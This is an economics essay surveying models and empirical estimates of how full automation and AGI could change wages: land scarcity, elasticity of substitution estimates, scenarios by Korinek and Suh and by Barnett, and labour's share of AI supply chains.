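Suppose output is T^γ(K+L)^(1-γ), where T is land, K is machines and L is labour. The wage is then (1-γ)(T/(K+L))^γ. With γ = 0.1, land receives 10 per cent of income. If the amount of land is fixed, a thousandfold rise in K+L halves the wage and raises land rents 500-fold.

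If machines and workers are imperfect substitutes, they combine in a CES bundle N, which replaces K+L in the formula. With a fixed workforce, the wage is then proportional to N^(1/σ - γ). As N grows, wages rise if 1/σ is greater than γ and fall if it is smaller, which is why the entry for decreasing returns is "could rise or fall". If land receives 10 per cent of income (γ = 0.1), wages rise only when σ is below 10. At σ = 2, a thousandfold rise in N raises the wage about 16-fold, even though land is fixed.

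The wage falls much further if land is hard to replace. Suppose land again starts with 10 per cent of income and machines are perfect substitutes for workers, but the elasticity between land and the bundle is 1/2 instead of 1. A thousandfold rise in K+L then cuts the wage to a ten-thousandth of its former level. Trammell and Korinek describe a model of this kind by Korinek and Stiglitz, in which land eventually receives almost all income and the wage tends to zero.

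Technology can offset the scarcity of land. Trammell and Korinek simplify a model by Robin Hanson in which land, equipment and labour combine in a Cobb-Douglas function, and capital can serve as equipment or as robots. Hanson estimated that growth would jump from 4.3 to 45 per cent a year once robots became cheap enough to use. In the simplified version, wages fall to zero despite this growth if technology makes both uses of capital more productive, and stagnate if it improves only the equipment.

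Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, uses decreasing returns to argue that people may eventually be unable to live on what they earn. He assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) can also do physical work and any new tasks. His long-run argument has the following premises:

- AGI substitutes fully for human labour, and its owners keep adding more of it.
- Production needs land, energy or other inputs that investment cannot expand.
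- Innovation eventually slows down too much to make up for their scarcity.
- An AGI system costs less to sustain than a human being.

Barnett supports the third premise by calculating that productivity growth of just 1 per cent a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Under the fourth premise, wages would no longer have the floor they had in pre-industrial economies, where the population shrank when wages fell below subsistence, and wages then recovered. A workforce of machines would keep growing until wages covered only the machines' energy.

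Barnett also argues that wages could fall in the short run because AGI may multiply faster than factories and railways. In the robots-and-equipment function, a hundred times as many workers and robots with the same equipment would cut the wage to a tenth of its previous level. He considers this plausible but expects faster innovation to offset much of the fall. He puts the probability of wages below subsistence at about one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125.

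According to the principle of comparative advantage, people can gain by specialising in the work at which they are relatively least bad, and trading. Barnett points out that even with these gains, they can earn too little to buy food.

The harder land is to replace, the sooner the long-run argument would matter. Suppose that wages start at 50 times subsistence and technology stands still. With γ = 0.1 in the Cobb-Douglas version, K+L would have to grow by a factor of about 10^17 before wages fell to subsistence. With an elasticity of 1/2 between land and everything else, a factor of about 62 would be enough. Barnett's long-run case is therefore strong if his premises hold, but his probability for 2045 is justified only if some input is severely scarce or the short-run mechanism operates.

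Wages below subsistence need not mean poverty. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to cause wages to collapse but most people to become much better off, because people also have other income, such as returns on investments.

### When capital moves away from workers

Trammell warns economists against the opposite mistake, which is to conclude that wages cannot fall under constant returns if capital and labour are at least slightly complementary. That is true when all capital is alike. But suppose that firms can use machines either in factories without workers or as equipment for people:

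Y = AM + √(EL), with M + E = K

Here M is the number of machines in workerless factories and A is what each produces. Firms move machines into these factories until equipment for workers earns A too, which leaves 1/(4A²) machines per worker and a wage of 1/(4A). With 100 machines per worker in total, better workerless factories have the following effect:

| A | Machines each person works with | Output per worker | Wage |
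|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 26 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 100.25 | 0.25 |

Output rises tenfold and the wage falls by 95 per cent, even though land is not scarce and the number of machines does not fall. The wage falls because the tools that people worked with have become more valuable in the workerless factories. The slope of the isoquant at the axis is 1/(4A²), where A is the productivity of those factories, so raising A lowers the slope.

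Better technology in the sector that employs people can keep wages from falling. If D multiplies that sector's output, the wage is D²/(4A), which stays constant when D grows at half the rate of A.

Acemoglu (2024) makes the more general point that, with competition and constant returns, more capital is guaranteed to raise wages only if it does not change the techniques firms use. In an exchange under Trammell's post, Barnett noted that he and Trammell had identified almost the same conditions for falling wages. Trammell took no position on how likely these conditions are, but thought he might be more pessimistic than Barnett because capital could also move away from workers.

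### The last stages of automation

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study what happens to wages on the way to full automation. They divide work into very small tasks that differ in complexity, measured by the computing power a machine needs to perform them. Machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time. This is the earlier task model with a rising β. For σ = 1/2, the wage is:

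| Tasks that machines can do | Wage, 4 machines per worker | Wage, 100 machines per worker |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 80% | 1 | 18.6 |
| 90% | 1 | 30.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 1.02 |
| all | 1 | 1 |

Automation first raises wages, because the remaining human tasks limit production and become valuable. Later it lowers them, because too many people compete for the few tasks left. With 4 machines per worker, the entire wage gain is gone once machines can do 80 per cent of tasks, even though output still needs people. Some people then do work that machines could do, so a worker earns no more than a machine.

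More machines delay the fall in wages, so Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and capital accumulation. At full automation, the wage is 1 however much people have saved.

"Scenarios for the Transition to AGI" (Korinek and Suh, 2024) simulates four scenarios. If human tasks have no maximum complexity and firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks in each period, output and wages both keep rising at about the pace of the past century. If machines can do every task within 20 years, or within 5, output grows about ten times as fast but wages collapse. In the fourth scenario, AI quickly automates a large block of work but leaves a long tail of harder tasks. Wages collapse, then recover once enough capital has accumulated to make labour scarce again, so the collapse would not show that people had become permanently replaceable.

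Society could also reserve some jobs, such as judge and priest, for people, or slow automation. With 100 machines per worker, stopping automation at 90 per cent of tasks would keep the wage at 30.5 instead of 1, but output per worker would be 55 instead of 101.

Trammell objects to Korinek and Suh's calculation of where wages would settle under perfect substitution. As he describes it, they fit a CES function to today's economy and then make the inputs perfect substitutes while holding the share parameter fixed. He argues there is no particular reason to hold that parameter fixed, and reports that Korinek confirmed this in discussion.

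In the running example, with 16 machines, 4 workers and Y = √(KL), the wage is 1. If σ goes to infinity with α fixed at 1/2, the function becomes ½K + ½L and the wage falls to 0.5, but the same procedure gives 0.71 if we count the machines in pairs and 5 if we count them in hundreds. Normalising at the starting point gives K/4 + L, which leaves the wage at 1. The objection applies to the level at which wages settle, but not to the finding that workers lose their scarcity value when machines can do the last tasks.

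Restrepo derives the wage level from the computing power (compute) needed to replace people. In his model, compute is the only input besides labour, and it grows without limit. A worker ends up doing the work that saves the most compute. If AI does that work too, the wage is the compute saved multiplied by the value of a unit of compute. If the work stays entirely human, the wage is lower, since at a higher wage automating the job would be profitable.

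For example, suppose that a unit of output needs one unit each of two tasks, and that a worker can do one unit of either task in a day. Computers need 1 unit of compute for the first task and 9 for the second, so a unit of output takes 10. A worker who does the second task saves 9 units of compute, which could produce 0.9 units of output, so the worker earns 0.9. Before computers, the same worker divided the day between both tasks and earned 0.5. If both tasks took the same amount of compute, the wage after full automation would also be 0.5. Workers therefore gain from specialising only if some of their work is harder for computers than the rest.

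Restrepo proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. He imagines a small group of workers setting up a zone without AGI and producing as they did before. With constant returns, they would produce as much per person as the old economy did. Under competition, no such rearrangement can raise total output, so their wages in the AGI economy must be at least as high.

Restrepo's result is compatible with Korinek and Suh's wage collapse because he starts from an economy with no compute. That economy is the first row of their table, where the wage is 1, the same as under full automation. Workers who already earn 30 because machines do 90 per cent of tasks could lose nearly all of that, and his result would still hold.

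Wages also depend on the path to full automation. When compute is scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. When compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, wages can jump up or down, and workers whose last task becomes automatable always lose.

The proof also fails if land or another input is scarce, because the workers in the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for it. Restrepo expects the damage to be limited, since AGI would help expand the supply of energy and usable land. He adds that the combined income from wages and such inputs would still rise. In the land example above, rents rise by far more than workers lose, but that helps only workers who own land.

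### Conditions under which technology must raise wages

*Robot Arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning, 2019) finds that new technology raises the average wage if investment goods, such as machines, become cheaper relative to consumer goods, as the data suggest they have. The 2017 version of the paper assumes constant returns to scale, competitive markets, a constant interest rate, and consumers who divide their spending in the same way whatever their income. It also assumes that labour is the only input in fixed supply. The paper compares economies that have finished adjusting, so the results do not cover the transition.

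With one good and one kind of labour, the unit cost function can be used to prove that better technology raises the wage. A machine's rental price equals the interest rate plus depreciation, so it is constant. Unit cost must equal 1, the price of output. Better technology lowers unit cost at the old prices, and only the wage can rise to bring it back to 1.

If there are several kinds of workers, at least one kind must gain, whatever happens to the price of machines. If people can move freely between occupations, pay differences stay fixed, so all wages rise together. Otherwise some workers may lose, although a tax on those who gain could compensate them.

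Full automation can undermine the theorem's premise of a constant interest rate. In the running example with σ = 2, suppose machines must earn 30 per cent a year to cover interest and depreciation. The economy settles at 25 machines per worker and a wage of 1.5. If technology raises output from any given inputs by 10 per cent, the wage rises to 3.3. If it raises output by 20 per cent instead, machines alone can make a unit of output at a cost equal to its price of 1, and no finite wage brings unit cost back up to 1. With any further improvement, machines earn more than 30 per cent even without workers. The economy then never settles at the old interest rate, and the theorem no longer applies.

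Caselli and Manning acknowledge that a rising interest rate can lower wages. In their formula, the change in total wages equals the extra output from better technology minus the increase in rental payments on all the machines in the economy. In the workerless factories above, for example, as A rises from 0.05 to 1, so does the rental price of a machine, and the increase in payments to machine owners exceeds the increase in output.

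## What estimates of the elasticity can and cannot show

Economists have published thousands of estimates of σ since 1961. Most are below 1, which makes labour essential in a CES function. But the estimates come from economies with plenty of workers, and a function that fits those economies closely may not describe an economy without workers.

### Estimates for capital and labour

*Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021) collects 3,186 estimates of the elasticity from 121 published studies. The mean is 0.9 if every study counts equally. Three quarters of the estimates lie between 0 and 1, 21 per cent are above 1, and 4 per cent are negative, which makes no economic sense.

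That mean is too high because of publication bias. A researcher who gets a negative elasticity knows something has gone wrong and tries another method, but one who gets an equally mistaken 2 may well publish it. If this happens often, imprecise studies should report higher elasticities, which is the pattern in the data. The average reported elasticity is about 0.49 plus 0.88 times the standard error, which measures an estimate's statistical uncertainty. Estimates with a standard error of 0.1 therefore average 0.58, and those with a standard error of 0.5 average 0.93. Setting the standard error to zero gives a corrected mean of about 0.5.

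Gechert and colleagues prefer an even lower figure, 0.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval that extends up to 0.6. Their estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.3 once they favour comparisons between industries over comparisons between countries and use information on firms' demand for capital rather than relying on their demand for labour alone. The second choice matters a great deal because estimates from the demand for capital average 0.4, while those from the demand for labour average about twice as much.

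Chirinko and Mallick (2014), in *The Substitution Elasticity, Factor Shares, Long-Run Growth, and the Low-Frequency Panel Model*, studied 35 American industries from 1960 to 2005. Under a CES function, a one per cent fall in the rental price of capital relative to the price of output raises K/Y by σ per cent. But firms take years to replace their equipment, so year-to-year changes understate long-run substitution. Chirinko and Mallick therefore filtered out fluctuations with cycles shorter than eight years. Their estimate of σ was 0.41 with the filter and 0.23 without it. Restricting the data to still slower movements barely changed the estimate, so the long-run value does not seem to be much higher than 0.41.

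Oberfield and Raval built their estimate of the elasticity up from individual manufacturing plants. When wages rise, each plant substitutes machines for workers, and customers switch to products from plants that already employed few workers. Both responses raise the economy's K/L. Suppose half of all plants, by cost, have a capital share of 20 per cent and the other half 40 per cent. If σ is 0.4 within each plant and the elasticity of demand for each plant's product is 4, the elasticity for the whole sector is 0.57. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) reports that their estimate for American manufacturing is between 0.5 and 0.7 and has fallen slightly since 1970.

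In *OECD labour share trends*, Del Río and Rebelo (2025) provide some of the newest estimates of σ, covering 29 countries. All are below 1, and they average 0.48 or 0.54, depending on the statistical method. They range from about 0.16 in Poland to 0.99 in Greece, with the United States at 0.70 to 0.76. On average, more machines per worker raised the labour share by 0.28 per cent a year, as expected when σ is below 1, but technology that favoured capital lowered it by 0.33 per cent a year. The calculation also implies that machines became less productive in most of these countries, which is strange because computers spread during those decades. Del Río and Rebelo offer several explanations, including errors in measuring capital.

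The best-known estimate above 1 is Karabarbounis and Neiman's 1.25, from 59 countries between 1975 and 2012. They compared long-run trends in labour's share with trends in the price of investment goods.

### Why the methods disagree

Technology changes along with prices, and ignoring it can produce almost any answer. With A and B as the productivity of machines and workers, the CES function implies

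change in ln(K/L) = σ × change in ln(w/r) + (1-σ) × change in ln(B/A)

Suppose that workers become 2 per cent more productive every year while machines do not. In the standard account of growth, wages and machines per worker then both rise by 2 per cent a year and the rental price of machines stays the same, whether σ is 0.2, 0.5 or 3. Someone who ignores the productivity growth sees K/L and w/r rise at the same rate and wrongly concludes that σ is 1.

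Oberfield and Raval object that neither Karabarbounis and Neiman nor Piketty controlled for this kind of technical change. But this omission may not explain much of the disagreement in the wider literature, since Gechert and colleagues found that different assumptions about technology made little systematic difference to the results. They found that comparing countries did affect the results systematically, probably because countries differ in many other ways that affect how much machinery their firms use.

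Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. When Chirinko and Mallick used value added instead of the gross value of output, their estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.54. Their estimate was also higher in the second half of their period (0.46) than in the first (0.34), whereas Oberfield and Raval found a slight decline. Errors in measuring the price of capital push estimates down, but by Chirinko and Mallick's calculation, such errors would have to make up at least 60 per cent of the variation in their price data for the true σ to be 1.

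An elasticity between 0.3 and 0.7 is therefore a reasonable reading of the evidence for ordinary machinery in rich countries.

### Estimates for AI and computing power

Very few estimates separate AI from other capital. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how far computing power and researchers can replace each other in improving AI. They used 27 annual observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their two main estimates of the elasticity are 2.58 and -0.10.

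The first estimate comes from relating computing power per employee to wages and the price of computing. Computing became far cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies used far more of it per researcher, so computing appears to substitute easily for researchers. The second estimate allows for the growing size of the companies' best models. If a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the newest model, the cost of an experiment has risen faster than wages. Researchers and experiments then look like strict complements, since the second estimate, -0.10, is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

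The companies do not publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of what the companies used for training. They took that fraction from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-size experiments constant, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Neither estimate is reliable enough to base conclusions on.

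In the model, the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers (σ) affects whether AI that does its own research could improve explosively with a fixed stock of computers. If σ is below 1, computing power limits research however many AI researchers there are. Labour limits output in the same way in the earlier sections, where it is the scarce input.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls these findings inconclusive and suggests better ways to measure σ. The most convincing would be an experiment that gives research teams random amounts of staff and computing power. A cheaper one is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or twice of both. In the running example, starting from K = L, doubling one input raises output by 33 per cent if σ is 1/2 and by 46 per cent if σ is 2. Few managers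 could judge their own productivity precisely enough to tell these cases apart. A tenfold increase in one input would make the difference clear, multiplying output by 1.8 if σ is 1/2 and by 4.3 if σ is 2, but few managers have seen such a large increase.

For generative AI in ordinary jobs, *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) estimates an elasticity across tasks of 1.17, with a standard error of 1.64. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about -2 to 4.4, so it includes every seriously proposed value. The estimate also depends almost entirely on one statistic, the fall in the extra pay that educated workers receive.

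Other models assume an elasticity. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* tries values from 0.8 to 1.6 because there are no direct estimates for AI in Latin America, the region it studies. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* calls the values at which AI would lower wages implausible because they are far above standard estimates. But those estimates are mostly for ordinary machines and provide little evidence about software that can write a report.

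There is more evidence that AI replaces some workers than there is about the value of σ. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that demand for substitutable skills such as writing and translation fell by 20 to 50 per cent in online labour markets. To turn this fall into an elasticity, we would also need to know how much AI customers used instead and how far its price had fallen relative to freelancers' pay.

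### A small term that changes everything

Even a perfect estimate of σ for today's economy would not tell us whether labour is essential. To see why, take the running example for σ = 1/2 and let each machine also produce a hundredth of a unit by itself:

Y = 2KL/(K+L) + 0.01K

This has the same form as the function with a choke wage in the section on the axes. With one machine per worker, the extra term adds one per cent to output. Hamermesh's formula then gives

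σ = (0.5 × 0.51)/(1.01 × 0.5) = 0.505

instead of 0.500. The standard error of Chirinko and Mallick's main estimate is 0.034, nearly seven times the difference. Nor would more variation in the data help much. Between half a machine and two machines per worker, a fourfold range, σ only rises from 0.502 to 0.515.

Far outside that range, the extra term dominates:

| Machines per worker | σ | Output per worker, without the term | Output per worker, with it | Wage | Labour share, with it |
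|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.505 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.76 | 1.82 | 1.92 | 1.65 | 86% |
| 100 | 17 | 1.98 | 2.98 | 1.96 | 66% |
| 1,000 | 417 | 2.00 | 12.0 | 2.00 | 17% |
| 10,000 | 4,902 | 2.00 | 102 | 2.00 | 2% |

Without the extra term, labour is essential, output per worker never exceeds 2, and the labour share tends to one as machines per worker increase. Adding the term means that a hundred machines can make a unit without labour, and output has no upper limit. In this case the labour share rises to 87 per cent at about 14 machines per worker, where σ passes 1, and then falls towards zero. An economist with data only from before that peak would see strong evidence that machines and workers are complements.

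The term does not change the wage, because what machines make by themselves does not affect what another worker adds. Either way, the wage tends to 2 as K/L grows. Whether the wage levels off depends on the rest of the function. If we add 0.01K to √(KL) instead, labour also becomes dispensable, but the wage is ½√(K/L), which rises without limit as K/L grows.

A high estimate also would not settle whether output can be produced without labour. Suppose that output follows the running example for σ = 2, except that every 1,000 units of output need at least one worker to supervise. Up to about 3,900 machines per worker, this requirement has no effect, and σ is exactly 2. Yet labour is essential, and output can never exceed 1,000 units per worker.

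### Functions in which σ varies

One response is to let σ change and to estimate how it changes. Growiec and Muck (2019), in *Isoelastic Elasticity of Substitution Production Functions*, did this with American data from 1948 to 2013. In the version that they slightly prefer, σ depends on the capital-output ratio:

σ = σ₀ × (K/Y relative to its average)^ψ

A CES function is the special case with ψ = 0, and the data reject it. Estimating all the equations together gives a σ₀ of 0.795 and a ψ of 1.03, so σ rises roughly in proportion to K/Y. σ stayed around 0.8 to 0.9 until the 1980s and then declined because K/Y fell, so capital and labour became stronger complements while computers were spreading through American offices.

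But the same formula gives σ = 1 if K/Y rises to 25 per cent above its average, or 12 per cent above with another estimation method. If we extrapolate the fitted function to zero labour, machines can still produce output, using about nine times as much capital per unit of output as the post-war average. A CES function fitted to the same data has σ = 0.757, so it makes labour essential and puts a ceiling on output.

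Growiec and Muck tried five other versions. In one of them, σ depends on the ratio of capital income to labour income. With their estimates, σ approaches 1 from below as machines accumulate but never crosses it, so labour stays essential. All six versions fit about equally well, and which fits best depends on the estimation method. Sixty-six years of data from the world's largest economy are therefore not enough to determine whether its σ is above or below 1.

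Growiec and Muck's family of functions includes Jones and Manuelli's from 1990, which adds a term proportional to K to a Cobb-Douglas function, as in the example with √(KL) above. Growth economists wanted a function that allowed accumulation to continue for ever, and adding that term was the simplest way to get one.

### When automation changes the function

A more basic objection to extrapolation is that the production function may not stay fixed. In the task model, σ across tasks is 1/2 whether machines can do 50, 90 or 99 per cent of the tasks. Suppose machines are plentiful enough for firms to use them in every task they can do. An economist who measured the elasticity between machines and workers at each of these stages, holding the set of automated tasks fixed, would get 1/2 every time, even though the ceiling on output would rise from 4 to 100 to 10,000 units per worker. When machines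 took over the last task, the elasticity would jump to infinity, which no one could have predicted from the earlier estimates.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this into a model of AI research. Better technology makes computing power more productive in the tasks AI already does and shrinks the fraction of tasks that only people can do. A one per cent improvement in technology shrinks that fraction by μ per cent. If μ is 1, doubling the technology level halves the human fraction. With σ = 1/2 across tasks, this quadruples the ceiling that human researchers place on output, without any change in σ. For this purpose, an estimate of μ would be more useful than another estimate of σ.

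Whitfill and Wu, for example, assume that AI contributed nothing to the companies' research before 2025. This is reasonable for most of the period, but it means their estimates describe research before AI began to do it.

Past estimates are still the best available guide to the near future, because machines per worker normally change slowly. In the American figures that Nerlove reported, capital grew about 3 per cent a year faster than the labour force, which would double K/L in 23 years. If K/L doubles from 1 to 2 in the example with the extra term, the labour share rises from 50 to 66 per cent. A forecaster who used the plain CES function would predict 67 per cent, an error of only one percentage point, despite being wrong about whether labour is essential.

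This defence works for the capital stock as a whole, but it is much weaker for AI. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* reports Korinek and McKelvey's estimates that American spending on computing power for AI grew by more than 140 per cent a year in 2024 and 2025, and that quality-adjusted AI output grew by more than 2,000 per cent a year. An input that grows more than twentyfold in a year moves outside the observed range almost immediately. The past elasticity can therefore be a poor guide to wages in translation even when it is a good guide to next year's wages across the economy.

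### Human work in the supply chain

It may be easier to measure how much human work AI and robots still need. *Explosive growth from substitution*, an online essay, argues that this matters more than the recent growth of AI revenue, and proposes estimating labour's share of the whole supply chain, from software and chip design through chip factories and data centres to electricity. Different people could study each stage without having to guess what AI will be able to do in future. The essay's author knows of no serious attempt so far.

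A measure of labour's share should include wages paid throughout the supply chain. Suppose customers spend $100 on an AI service. The provider pays $10 in wages and $60 to its suppliers, and its owners receive the rest. If the suppliers spend a quarter of their revenue on wages, that adds $15. If they also pay $24 to their own suppliers, who spend 40 per cent of it on wages, that adds $9.60. Labour's share of the service is then at least 34.6 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if only the provider's wages are counted.

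The labour share has two drawbacks as a measure of how close machines are to producing alone. First, it depends on profits. If a dominant chip maker doubles its profit margin, labour's share of the chain's income falls, even though the chips take as much human work to make as before. Second, a high share does not show that labour is essential. In the example with the extra term, workers receive 86 per cent of income at 10 machines per worker, although the machines could produce without them.

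Measuring in hours of work avoids the first problem and is easier to interpret. Suppose a robot does 40,000 hours of work in its lifetime, and building and maintaining it takes 2,000 hours of human work across the whole supply chain. An hour of human work then provides 20 hours of robot work. If robots can do every other task, people can raise the ceiling on output up to twentyfold by building robots. If each robot takes only 200 hours of human work, they can raise it up to 200-fold, and if it takes none, there is no ceiling. A series of such figures over several years would show how fast the ceiling is rising, which σ does not show.

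Such figures should separate the work of making another robot of the same kind from the work of designing a better one. Designing a chip takes the same number of hours however many are made, so design work limits how fast chips improve but not how many a factory can make.

*Explosive growth from substitution* compares labour with land in the Industrial Revolution. It cites Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), who found that Britain's population, wages and capital all grew quickly after 1750 while land rents stayed almost flat. Rents should have risen sharply if production had needed as much land per unit of output as before. The essay says they didn't because coal and steam replaced wood, animals and the land that supported them. Britain still needed land to grow food, but growth took off because production needed much less land per unit of output. Growth could take off in the same way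 if production came to need much less labour per unit of output, even if it still needed some.

AI already leaves little work for people in a few narrow tasks. Li and colleagues calculate that in sorting images into two categories, a small AI system replaces 80 per cent of the labour and a medium-sized one replaces 91 per cent, so the share left for people falls from 20 to 9 per cent. Further gains get harder as the system grows. With 500 categories, one per cent more training raises the share of labour replaced by 0.54 per cent for a small system but only 0.11 per cent for a medium-sized one. These figures cover only the sorting, not the work of building the system, making its chips or supplying its power.

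In physical production, too, there is a gap between automating one stage and automating the whole chain. Some factories run for hours or days with nobody inside, but people repair the machines, deliver the materials and make the replacement parts. No existing supply chain makes machines from raw materials without human work. To show that labour is dispensable, an unattended system would have to keep running and replace its own machines as they wear out.
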